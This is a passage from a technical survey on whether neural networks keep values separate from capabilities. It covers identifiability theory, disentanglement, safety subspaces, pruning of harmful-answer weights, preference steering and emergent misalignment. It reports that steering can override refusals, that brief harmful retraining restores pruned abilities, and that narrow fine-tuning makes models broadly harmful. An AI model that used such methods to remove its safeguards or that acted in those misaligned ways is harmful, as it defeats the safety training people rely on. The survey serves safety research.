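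This solution fails when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit Georges Darmois with a construction from 1952 that shows why. A researcher starts with a quantity from the recordings, such as how often each agent reaches the coin, then ranks each agent's average number of steps among agents that reach the coin equally often. That percentile rank has the same distribution in every group, so it is independent of how often the agent reaches the coin. The two components are independent, but neither is "wants the coin" or "plans well". The same construction works from any other starting quantity.

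*Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) generalised Darmois's construction and showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. Hyvärinen and colleagues call the 2019 theorem by Locatello and colleagues a slight variation on Darmois. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the earlier work and regard their explicit construction of completely entangled factors as the main novelty. The lack of a unique solution affects the β-VAE directly, because its prior is the same for every example. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves that such models do not determine their factors.

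### What happened in practice

In the 2019 paper, Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods (the β-VAE and five relatives), seven image data sets, six strengths for each method's disentangling term and 50 random seeds, which determine the starting weights, among other things. The data sets included the true factors of each image, so the researchers could score how well each model had separated them.

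The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the random seed. A poor setting often outscored a good one when it had a luckier seed.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify, without labels, the runs that happened to disentangle the factors well. Reconstruction error and the other quantities that can be computed without labels had no clear relation to disentanglement. Settings chosen with labels on one data set did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on another in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the measure of disentanglement also changed. Most methods made random samples from the encoder less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and these generally became more correlated as the disentangling term got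 stronger.

The 2020 version extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions. Both studies used simple images. The original study gave every method the same network architecture, so it did not test whether a better one would help.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary data, but real data have structure that an inductive bias may exploit. Locatello and colleagues say this requires both a method that favours particular solutions and data for which those solutions are right. A β-VAE that happened to favour z₁ and z₂ over u and v would succeed, but no one could confirm that from the data alone.

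In theory, several kinds of structure in the data are enough to separate the factors. One is order in time. If two factors are independent of each other at every delay, and each depends strongly enough on its own past, the data provide far more constraints than a shuffled data set would. Side information such as class labels can also be enough, as *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes, but that is a form of supervision.

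*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead restricts how the factors produce the data. If the factors' influence is suitably sparse, meaning roughly that each affects its own limited set of observed quantities, one can recover them except for their order and the scale of each. This might help separate the coin's position from the colour of a wall, since they affect different parts of a picture. It looks less promising for separating wanting the coin from planning well, because both affect almost every step the agent takes. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) also acknowledges that the sparsity assumption has practical limits.

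### Runs that agree and runs that are right

Runs with different random seeds can all produce the same representation and still fail to recover the factors that generated the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if every run that reaches the best possible score produces the same one, up to a stated kind of transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the factors that generated the data. If every run on the grid recordings produced u and v, the representation would be statistically identifiable but not structurally identifiable, because u and v mix wanting with planning.

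Exact agreement is too much to expect of real networks, so Nelson and colleagues allow an error ε. They treat a network as an encoder followed by a decoder and assume that training fixes the outputs of the whole. Suppose also that the decoder nearly preserves distances, stretching or shrinking small ones by a factor of at most 1 + L. Any two runs then have encoders that match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of

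ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that don't depend on the model. The reason is that both runs connect their representations to the same outputs while nearly preserving distances, so the map from one representation to the other must nearly preserve distances as well. Only rotations, reflections and shifts do so exactly. The error is 0 when L is 0, but grows quickly: the square root is already 0.14 when L is 0.01, and 0.46 when L is 0.1.

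This leaves the rotation that caused the trouble with u and v. To remove it, Nelson and colleagues apply linear ICA after training. They first whiten the representation, making its dimensions uncorrelated and equal in variance, and then rotate it so that the distribution along each axis looks as little like a bell curve as possible. Only the order and signs of the components remain ambiguous. A researcher would still have to work out which component was the value, and whether a high number meant wanting the coin or avoiding it.

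For the components to be the true factors, the factors must also be independent and not normally distributed, the decoder must rebuild the data perfectly, and the process that generated the data must nearly preserve distances. A white square sliding across a black picture satisfies the last condition, because a small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. An agent's desire for a coin probably doesn't satisfy it, because a slight increase might change nothing for most agents but make one that was almost indifferent take a completely different path.

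The recipe, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA, did well on images. Nelson and colleagues measured modularity, the extent to which each number in the representation encodes only one true factor. Averaged over four data sets, the recipe scored 0.65, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE and 0.39 for an ordinary autoencoder alone. On the only data set of real photographs, which showed a robot set-up, the recipe scored 0.44 and the best specialised method scored 0.51. The comparison used labels to choose each method's settings, so it shows what the methods can achieve at their best and doesn't show how to pick good runs without labels.

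Nelson and colleagues ran a test closer to practical use, on microscope images of cells. In such images, differences between laboratories and microscopes get mixed up with the biological differences that researchers care about. They trained classifiers to detect whether a particular gene had been altered, then tested them on batches of images left out of training. For the gene MTOR, the score rose from 0.663 with the raw representation to 0.705 after whitening and ICA, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.679, so the choice of directions mattered. But there is good reason to expect the technical and biological factors to be independent here, since the choice of microscope need not depend on which gene was altered.

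### The last layer of a language model

The final representations of language models are unusually stable. A model that predicts the next token computes a vector f(x) for the text so far, x, and has a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two such models assign the same probabilities, their last-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map.

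The proof compares two tokens, A and B. Because both models give the same ratio of probabilities, taking logarithms gives

(g′(A) − g′(B))·f′(x) = (g(A) − g(B))·f(x),

where the primes mark the second model. If f(x) has M entries, M suitable pairs of tokens give M such equations, and solving them expresses f′(x) as a fixed matrix times f(x). This requires the M differences between token vectors to be linearly independent in both models, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. They show that GPT-2 and GPT-3 have the required mathematical form.

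A linear map can still mix values with capabilities. Suppose the last layer of one model holds 1 for wanting the coin and 0.2 for planning well, and the model's vector for "left" minus its vector for "right" is (2, 1). The log-odds of going left are 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2. Another model could store the sum of those two numbers, 1.2, and their difference, 0.8, and its vector for "left" minus its vector for "right" could be (1.5, 0.5). Its log-odds are 1.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2, so the two models make the same prediction.

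Mixing of this kind leaves each factor readable along its own direction, as with the two neurons that both responded to a preference and a wall. But some linear maps make it harder to remove one factor cleanly. Suppose a third model stores value plus skill in its first number and skill in its second. A probe can read the value by subtracting the second from the first. If a researcher erases the direction the probe uses, both numbers become skill plus half the value. The probe then outputs zero, but the value is still present, mixed with the skill. In the original model, the same procedure would have removed the value and left the skill untouched. To get that result in the third model, the researcher would also need to know the direction for skill.

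The diversity condition can fail, and models can have representations of different sizes. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) covers both cases. It proves that models with the same next-token probabilities still match linearly, but only on the parts of their representations that affect those probabilities. It also shows that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds in all such models or in none. For example, if a direction separates English text from other text in one model, a corresponding direction does so in the others. A linear direction for a value could likewise result from what the model predicts rather than from chance differences between training runs.

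This stability also limits how much more we can learn from the last layer than from behaviour. Suppose the coin-lover and the coin-hater with the backwards planner were language models that gave the same probabilities in every context. Under the diversity condition, their last layers would be the same up to a linear map, however different their earlier layers were, so we couldn't use the last layer to work out which model was which.

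Two real models' predictions never match exactly, and Nelson and colleagues cite work showing that a small KL divergence between those predictions does not guarantee similar representations. Their own theorem extends to earlier layers only if later layers nearly preserve distances, which they say is hard to test. When they compared two separately trained copies of the small language model Pythia-160M, ICA closed only 25% of the gap between the best match by reordering dimensions and the best match by rotation.

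### When wanting and planning go together

Most of these methods assume that the factors are independent, which is a poor assumption for values and skills. If the agents in the recordings had trained for different lengths of time on reaching coins, those that trained longer would probably both want the coin more and plan better. Suppose the correlation between wanting the coin and planning skill is 0.6, and both still follow bell curves with variance 1.

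The β-VAE now penalises the true pair, z₁ and z₂. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the pair's distribution and the prior, which is −½ ln(1 − 0.6²), or about 0.22. The mixed pair, (z₁ + z₂)/1.79 and (z₁ − z₂)/0.89, has no penalty because its two dimensions are independent and each has variance 1, which matches the prior. This part of the objective therefore favours the mixed pair, whereas it scored both pairs equally when the factors were independent.

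There are other independent pairs. One keeps z₁, how much an agent wants the coin, and replaces z₂ with (z₂ − 0.6z₁)/0.8, which is how much better the agent plans than z₁ would predict. A probe would recover the value perfectly from z₁. But lowering z₁ by 1 while holding the other number fixed would lower planning skill by 0.6, so the value part would fail the swap test.

Applying ICA after training does not solve this. Its whitening step makes the components uncorrelated, so they can't match true factors that are correlated. The 2019 theorem covers only independent factors, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones, so correlation is unlikely to make the factors recoverable without labels.

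Disentanglement methods look for factors that vary across the data, but a single trained agent may have a value that never varies. If the agent wants the coin in every grid, a method applied only to its representations has no variation from which to learn a separate dimension for that value. At most, the method might find one for the coin's position, which does vary.

Some researchers assume a causal structure among the factors instead of independence. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a swinging pendulum and a lamp, whose positions together determine where the pendulum's shadow falls and how long it is. A causal model can represent the shadow's dependence on the other two. A causal model of the agents would have to represent how training, desire and skill affect one another, and unlabelled recordings do not in general determine that either.

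## Do ordinarily trained networks already keep values apart?

Unlabelled data can't show which of many possible factors are the real ones. But a network might still keep its values apart from its capabilities without being trained to, and researchers can use labels to search a trained network for this separation. Saha and colleagues developed such a search and a test of whether the parts it finds do separate jobs. They tried their method on simple decision tasks, pictures and sentences, so their results are evidence about values only by analogy.

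### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

The search multiplies a network's representation by a matrix Q and divides the resulting numbers into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B and one for everything else. The kinds of separation the search can find depend on how tightly Q is constrained.

In the strictest version, Q can only reorder the neurons, so each function needs its own neurons. That version fails for the two neurons that each mixed the agent's preference with the position of a wall, but letting Q rotate the representation by 45 degrees solves that case. A rotation isn't enough if one neuron holds value plus skill and another holds skill alone, because Q then has to subtract the second neuron's activation from the first's, which skews the representation.

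Saha and colleagues therefore also let Q be any invertible linear map, but limited how unevenly it could stretch different directions. Without this limit, the map could magnify differences too small to matter to the network. In a few of the image experiments, the limit was loose enough that the map stretched some directions about 10,000 times as much as others.

To test a split, they remove one block while the network runs and measure how much accuracy it loses on each task. The double dissociation index is

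(the smaller of the two intended losses) − (the larger of the two unintended losses),

or 0 if the result is negative. For example, they trained ten small recurrent networks, which feed their own state back into themselves at every time step, to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. The average accuracies were:

| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
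|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. That is close to the maximum for these networks, because guessing between two possible answers gives 50% accuracy and so no intended loss can be much more than 37 points. Removing the remaining block lowers accuracy on both tasks about equally (last row), so the tasks also share some machinery. Only the linear map revealed this split. Reordering and rotation scored near zero for every block size tried.

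Saha and colleagues checked whether a sufficiently flexible map could produce a split in any network. Random maps that stretched the representation just as unevenly scored 0.001, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01, compared with 0.26 for maps fitted to the true answers.

### When the split follows the neurons

Another set of networks learned 11 tasks at once. Saha and colleagues chose two that have little in common: pointing away from a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They trained one version of the network with neurons that apply a function called softplus to their input and another with neurons that apply tanh. Both versions solved all the tasks with over 95% accuracy, but they organised them differently:

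| What Q may do | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Assign neurons to tasks | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotate | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any linear map, within the limit | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search over ways to assign neurons raised the tanh network's score only to 0.08. Both networks had the same tasks and training objective, so an apparently minor design choice determined whether the separation lined up with the neurons. This matters to a developer who wants to freeze or remove the weights that hold a value.

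The networks did not separate tasks that share a computation. In one pair of tasks, they compared two stimuli with or without a delay between them. In another, they compared the stimuli with or without a distracting signal. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for these pairs was about 0.05 in softplus networks and almost 0 in tanh networks.

A value and a skill normally work together on the same task, so this test needs tasks that depend mostly on one or the other. For the agent in the grid, one task should need the preference but hardly any navigation, such as choosing between an apple and a coin that are both one step away. The other should need navigation but not the preference, such as walking to a square that the experimenter names. If the preference is separate, removing its block should make the agent choose randomly between the apple and the coin without affecting its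 ability to walk to the named square.

### Pictures and sentences

Saha and colleagues also searched networks that others had trained. For the image network Swin-Base, they took 800 photographs and redrew each in the styles of 800 artworks, so they knew which pictures shared a scene and which shared a style. They then looked for one block that places pictures of the same scene close together and another that does the same for pictures in the same style.

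On new pictures, a linear map separated style from content well. A picture's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block did. Neighbours in the content block shared its content 5 times as often as those in the style block. A rotation gave factors of 7 and 2.6, and reordering the neurons gave about 1, meaning no separation. Most other image networks behaved similarly, but in the ResNet family the search could barely separate style from content.

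The language model Pythia-410M gave a similar result for grammar and meaning. With a linear map, the meaning block was 94% worse than the grammar block at finding a sentence with the same grammatical structure. The grammar block was 66% worse than the meaning block at finding a paraphrase.

Saha and colleagues used ablation only on the recurrent networks, although the abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation. They scored the image and language models by retrieval, and they list as a next step ablating the content block to see whether object recognition suffers. The image and language results therefore show that the information is separated, but they don't yet show causal separation.

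That gap can be large. In the motion and colour networks, the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion accounted for 77% of the variation, yet deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks evidently used a larger subspace that included this direction.

In all these searches, someone had to specify the two functions by providing either the correct answers to each task or pairs of examples that share one factor. For a value, the pairs would have to be situations that differ only in what the agent wants, which are harder to produce than repainted photographs.

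### Safety subspaces

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, a disposition closer to a value than artistic style is. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for it in five open Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Earlier defences relied on the assumption that safety training changes a model's weights along identifiable directions, which a developer could protect during later training.

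Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such directions by subtracting each model's weights before alignment training from its weights afterwards. They used singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much the weights changed along them, and took the top-ranked ones as the candidate safety subspace. Alignment training also teaches models to follow instructions, so the researchers made a second candidate subspace from models they had fine-tuned (trained further) only on safe answers.

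Next, they fine-tuned the models on 20,000 maths problems, 4,000 harmful answers, or a mixture of the two. The candidate subspace captured about the same fraction of the change from harmful training as from maths training, and a random subspace of equal size captured about as much. If the candidate subspace were specific to safety, the changes from harmful training, but not those from maths training, should have been concentrated in it.

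The directions did differ in how strongly they affected behaviour. Here are the results for Qwen-2.5 1.5B after training on the mixture, when the researchers kept only part of the weight change from training. Another language model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the change kept | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| The part in a random half of the directions | 0.52 | 1.68 |
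| The part in the top half of the alignment directions | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 |

With the alignment directions, maths accuracy rose by 8 points and harmfulness by 0.25, compared with 5 points and 0.13 with random directions. Any change to the weights along the alignment directions seems to have a large effect, whether useful or harmful. Removing them did not help either, because harmfulness fell about as fast as when the researchers removed random directions, and maths accuracy fell faster.

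Ponkshe and colleagues then compared the main directions of the changes made by different kinds of training, using a measure that runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. The greatest overlap was between harmful training and maths training, although alignment and harmful training might be expected to act on the same directions because they affect safety in opposite ways. The models' representations showed no clear division either. Two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with a set of maths prompts.

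These overlaps do not rule out a separate direction for safety, because they are measured only along the directions in which representations vary most. Suppose a model's internal state varies by 100 units with the topic of a request and by 1 unit with whether the request is harmful. Topic would be the main direction for both harmful and harmless requests, so their overlap would be almost complete. A probe that ignored topic could still identify every harmful request.

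### Do the two results conflict?

Saha and colleagues found clear separation and Ponkshe and colleagues found none, but they compared different kinds of tasks. The tasks that Saha and colleagues found to be separate, pointing away from a stimulus and comparing two stimuli, share no computation. Refusing a harmful request and answering a useful one both require understanding the request, so they resemble the overlapping tasks that Saha and colleagues could not separate either.

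The searches also differed. Saha and colleagues used labels to look for the best possible split, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the directions that changed most in training were specific to safety. This second method could miss a direction that was specific to safety but changed little. Much of the second study also concerned weights, which can be thoroughly mixed even when the representation they produce is not.

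A labelled search of the weights does find some separation. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for individual weights that a model needs in order to write harmful answers. They gave each weight w the score

w × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the model's loss on a harmful answer, which is low when the model finds that answer likely. If w is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the answer less likely. The researchers picked the weights with the strongest effect of this kind, excluded any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

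Orgad and colleagues removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers became much rarer, even under attacks that normally get around a model's refusals, while scores on most general tests stayed nearly the same. The largest drop was in following instructions, and the models also refused more harmless questions about money. Removing weights found using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced others, such as hate speech. When the researchers instead removed the weights for refusing, the models could still write harmful answers, so each function can be removed without removing the other.

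This separation was much weaker in models without alignment training. In successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, the separation extended beyond refusal only once training began to reward preferred answers over rejected ones. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training reorganises the weights, although they note that its effect is hard to distinguish from that of more training in general. The method also failed to isolate factual knowledge, so it does not find a separation in everything it is applied to.

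The removed weights probably did not hold a value. When the researchers also prevented a pruned model from refusing, it often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. A model that had only lost the aim of complying should still write coherently, so the damage looks more like a lost ability. The underlying knowledge mostly survived, since the pruned models could still recognise and explain harmful requests, and a little training on harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer them.

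### Moral, grammatical and economic good

If a model's idea of what is morally good affects its judgement of facts, its representations of values and knowledge are mixed in a way that matters. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this in *Value Entanglement* with 17 sentences about actions ranging from very wrong to very virtuous. They wrote four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, and another four that mentioned a cheap or expensive object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist.

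Human raters judged morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the two ratings. For the model Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10 for grammar, the model gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, but 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water.

The influence ran mostly from morality to the other ratings. Qwen's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's and hardly depended on grammar. Its ratings of an object's worth had a correlation of 0.73 with the morality of the action in the sentence, but at most 0.3 with the object's actual price. Some newer models handled grammar well but still confused economic value with morality. GPT-5.4 Nano's economic ratings, for example, had a correlation of 0.46 with morality. People may make a milder version of the same mistake,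 but Cho and colleagues did not check this, because they compared the economic ratings with shop prices and not with people's estimates.

To see whether moral information caused the errors, the researchers found a "morality direction" by subtracting the model's average representation of 48 bad actions from its average representation of 48 good ones. Ordinary ablation, which sets the representation's value along this direction to 0, had no reliable effect, so they flipped the value's sign instead, for example from 3 to −3. Flipping it in Qwen's middle layers raised the correlation between economic ratings and true prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved, while judgements about the size of animals and the temperature of US states did not change. The correlation between Qwen's moral ratings and human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68.

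Flipping works better than removal, which is odd. If a rating were simply the price plus a moral contribution, say 5 − 2 = 3, removing the contribution would give the right answer, 5, while flipping it would give 7, which is as wrong as 3. Perhaps moral information also reaches the rating through other layers, and flipping it in one layer cancels some of that. Cho and colleagues also suspect, but do not know, that the model may represent morality redundantly. If it does, a developer who erased a value from one place would leave copies elsewhere.

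The entanglement was present before and after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Cho and colleagues suggest it begins with ordinary text, in which people use the word "good" for deeds, meals and sentences. They measured how models judge goodness, which may differ from what the models aim at. They leave to future work how these judgments relate to the models' choices.

### Values with and without a prompt

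A language model can express a value because of its training or because a prompt tells it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared these two sources for ten values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, including benevolence, power and security. They collected answers to real users' questions, with and without an instruction to hold a particular value. For each condition, they subtracted the average representation of answers that did not express the value from the average for those that did. This gave each value an "intrinsic" direction from the answers without the instruction and a "prompted" direction from the answers with it.

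The two directions partly overlap. To isolate what is unique to one, Han and colleagues removed its component along the other. For example, if the intrinsic direction were (3, 1) and the prompted one (2, 0), the unique intrinsic part would be (0, 1). They then added each direction to the representations of Qwen2.5 7B and measured how much more strongly the model endorsed the value in a questionnaire with a six-point scale. The average gains over five languages were:

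| Direction added | Gain |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 |
| Prompted | 2.21 |
| Intrinsic, unique part | 0.47 |
| Prompted, unique part | 1.62 |

The intrinsic direction loses most of its effect without the shared part, so the shared part seems to encode much of the value's meaning. The shared part also reproduces Schwartz's arrangement of values, in which benevolence is close to universalism and opposite achievement. The part unique to the intrinsic direction makes the model's wording more varied.

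The unique prompted part is similar for all ten values, and it mainly makes the model follow instructions. Adding it made models more likely to obey system prompts that conflicted with their safety training. It also made them better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation, but it hardly helped them produce output in the JSON data format, which Han and colleagues considered beyond the models' existing abilities. So it appears to change how a model tends to use its skills without adding to them. Of all the directions in the study, this one may be the closest to a value in the sense of something the model's choices aim at, although it is not one of the ten values the researchers set out to find.

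The experiment provides less evidence about whether the skills stayed intact, because the researchers chose a steering strength that limited the loss. Stronger steering lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and they used the strongest setting that kept the drop under 5 points.

### Representing goodness and driving choice

A model might represent which actions people call good without preferring those actions, just as a person can know a religion's rules without following them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) therefore inferred preferences from choices. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, recorded which task the model did, and assigned the tasks the utilities that best explained these choices. Then they trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's representation of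 it.

The probe worked well on new tasks, with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and almost as well on topics left out of its training. But it might have been detecting a property of each task, such as harmfulness, rather than how much the model favoured it. To test this, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to act as an evil character. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones for the normal assistant, but 1.15 points higher for the evil character. A similar probe on a separate text-reading model still scored harmful tasks lower.

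Steering with the direction also changed Gemma's choices. When the researchers added it to the representation of one task and subtracted it from that of the other, the probability of choosing the first task rose to about 0.99. With the signs reversed, it fell to about 0.01. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. Steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32.

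The direction predicted choices slightly better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering with it had no comparable effect in Qwen, so accurate prediction did not guarantee control. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture, which uses only some of its parts for each token, may interfere with steering at a single layer.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar gap for conflicting instructions, such as one asking for bullet points and another for a numbered list. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that best separated the two cases scored only 0.156 for steering and made the model refuse and repeat itself. The best steering score was 0.530.

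The direction in Gemma holds the model's evaluation of a task, but even this is not quite a value. The standard behind the evaluation must come from somewhere else, since changing the character reversed the evaluation while the direction stayed the same. In this respect, the direction resembles a value function, which estimates how good an option is without specifying what makes it good. Raising the score of one particular coin would send the grid agent to that coin, but it would not make the agent seek coins in general. To pass the swap test, a researcher would have to find and replace the standard.

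Gilg and colleagues found several perpendicular directions that predicted preferences, so erasing this one might leave the information readable from the others. This direction also distinguishes true statements from false ones, and steering with it can override refusals. A probe trained on the normal assistant was useless for a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be sadistic, so changing a model's preferences by altering its weights may move them to where the old probe no longer detects them.

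### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves in almost every area, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This would be surprising if the model's dispositions were scattered through its separate skills. It suggests that something shared across skills influences behaviour in all of them.

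Cho and colleagues cite several studies that trace the different kinds of misbehaviour to a common subspace. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads, which move information between tokens, in three separately fine-tuned models by how much they contributed to the misbehaviour. Three of the top five heads were the same in every model. Replacing the top heads' contributions with those from the original model greatly reduced misaligned answers, while replacing random heads in the same layers did much less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning shifted the representations of the training prompts and of the broader test questions in partly the same directions.

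Orgad and colleagues identified weights that contribute to emergent misalignment and set them to zero before fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but it spread much less to other subjects. Removing weights found with one subject often also limited the spread when models were trained on another. Removing the weights for writing harmful answers on request did not limit the spread, so emergent misalignment and answering harmful requests depend on at least partly different weights.

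There is good evidence that the skill taught by fine-tuning can stay intact. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, and that stopping training early usually avoids the misalignment while keeping more than 90% of the task performance. There is less evidence that general abilities stay intact. Orgad and colleagues found that their pruning largely preserved them. In the attention-head study, no model's score on a maths test changed by more than one question, but the test had only 30 questions.

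According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the usual measure of emergent misalignment does not distinguish misaligned answers from those of a model that has simply become less capable, and its results change substantially with the choice of judge. These problems may help explain why researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, while *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work that found it in many model families and sizes. The newer benchmark pairs each harmful fine-tune with a harmless one and reports capability separately.

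Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so far. Cho and colleagues suspect value entanglement, where a model represents many kinds of good close together, so training that reverses one also reverses others, but they have not yet tested this. If they are right, a model's values could be fairly separate from its skills but so mixed together that a developer could not change one value without disturbing the rest.

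## What supervision is enough to separate one group of factors from the rest?

Saha and colleagues found their splits by supplying correct answers or matched examples for the two functions they wanted to separate. Recordings alone can't identify the true set of factors, because a rotated set fits them equally well, but a fairly small amount of added information can rule the rotation out. The results below come from work on images, robots and simulated data, and the theorems apply to values and skills only where those satisfy the assumptions.

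### Side information

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* proves that one extra observation about each example can be enough. It could be a class label, the time of the recording or the previous frame of a video, as long as the distribution of the factors depends on it.

Suppose the agents in the grid come from two training programmes, and the researcher knows which programme each agent came from. Within each programme, an agent's desire for the coin, z₁, and its planning skill, z₂, are independent and normally distributed. In programme A, both have variance 1. In programme B, desire has variance 4 and skill still has variance 1. The rotated pair, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, is independent in programme A, but in programme B its covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Requiring independence within each programme therefore rules out the rotated pair.

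A change in averages alone would not have been enough. If desire averaged 2 in programme B, with every variance still 1, both rotated quantities would shift by about 1.41 and stay independent. In such cases the method, iVAE (identifiable VAE), recovers only linear mixtures of the factors. When more than the averages change, it can usually recover each factor separately, though not their order or scale.

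Like the other results in this section, this one assumes that the process turning factors into data is one-to-one, so different factors never produce the same data (iVAE also allows some added noise). It also assumes that the factors are independent once the label is known. If longer training strengthens both desire and skill, knowing the programme won't make them independent. Using training time as the label would help only if nothing else linked desire and skill.

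### Pairs that differ in a few factors

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) replaced the label with pairs of examples. The second example in each pair keeps some of the first one's factors and gets new random values for the rest. The method requires only the number of factors that changed, not which ones.

In one pair of agents, both have a desire of 1.4, but the first has a skill of 0.2 and the second has a skill of 1.2. In the rotated representation, the first agent is (1.13, 0.85) and the second is (1.84, 0.14). Both numbers differ between the agents, so a learner given the information that only one factor differs can reject the rotation.

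The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous and that the same number of factors changes in every pair. For each factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one held fixed in both of two different pairs. Under these conditions, the learner recovers every factor, up to their order and a change of scale for each.

In practice, the number of changes between the two examples is unknown and varies. Locatello and colleagues estimated it by measuring how far the encoder's bell curves for the two examples diverge in each dimension. If the divergences are 0.1, 0.3 and 4.1, the threshold is halfway between the smallest and the largest, at 2.1. The first two dimensions count as shared, and the method averages them so that they hold the same value for both examples. This rule always counts correctly if the encoder is already disentangled, which isn't guaranteed beforehand.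 Even so, across more than 15,000 models and five image data sets, training on pairs reliably produced disentangled representations, and the researchers did not need labels to pick out the good runs.

### Content and style

Assuming that the factors are independent remains a problem, because an agent's desires and skills probably influence each other. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They divide the factors into content c, which is the same for both members of every pair, and style s, which may change. They try only to recover the content as a whole, without separating the factors inside it.

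An encoder g block-identifies the content if its output satisfies

g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h.

The output then contains all the information about the content and nothing else. Suppose the content consists of two skills with values 0.2 and 0.5. An encoder that outputs their sum and difference, 0.7 and −0.3, meets the definition because both skills can be recovered from those numbers. It would no longer meet the definition if it added a little of the agent's desire to either number.

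The training objective, which the encoder minimises, is

the average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x̃ are the two members of a pair. The squared distance pushes the encoder to give both the same output. On its own, this would allow an encoder that outputs 0.5 for everything. The entropy H prevents that, because it is highest when the outputs fill their range, here between 0 and 1, as evenly as possible.

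The proof first shows that an encoder with the best possible score exists. This encoder converts the true content to percentile ranks using the Darmois construction, which also shows why unlabelled learning cannot generally recover the true factors. Its output is the same for both items in every pair and fills the range evenly, so no encoder can score better. Any other encoder with the best score must also have both properties.

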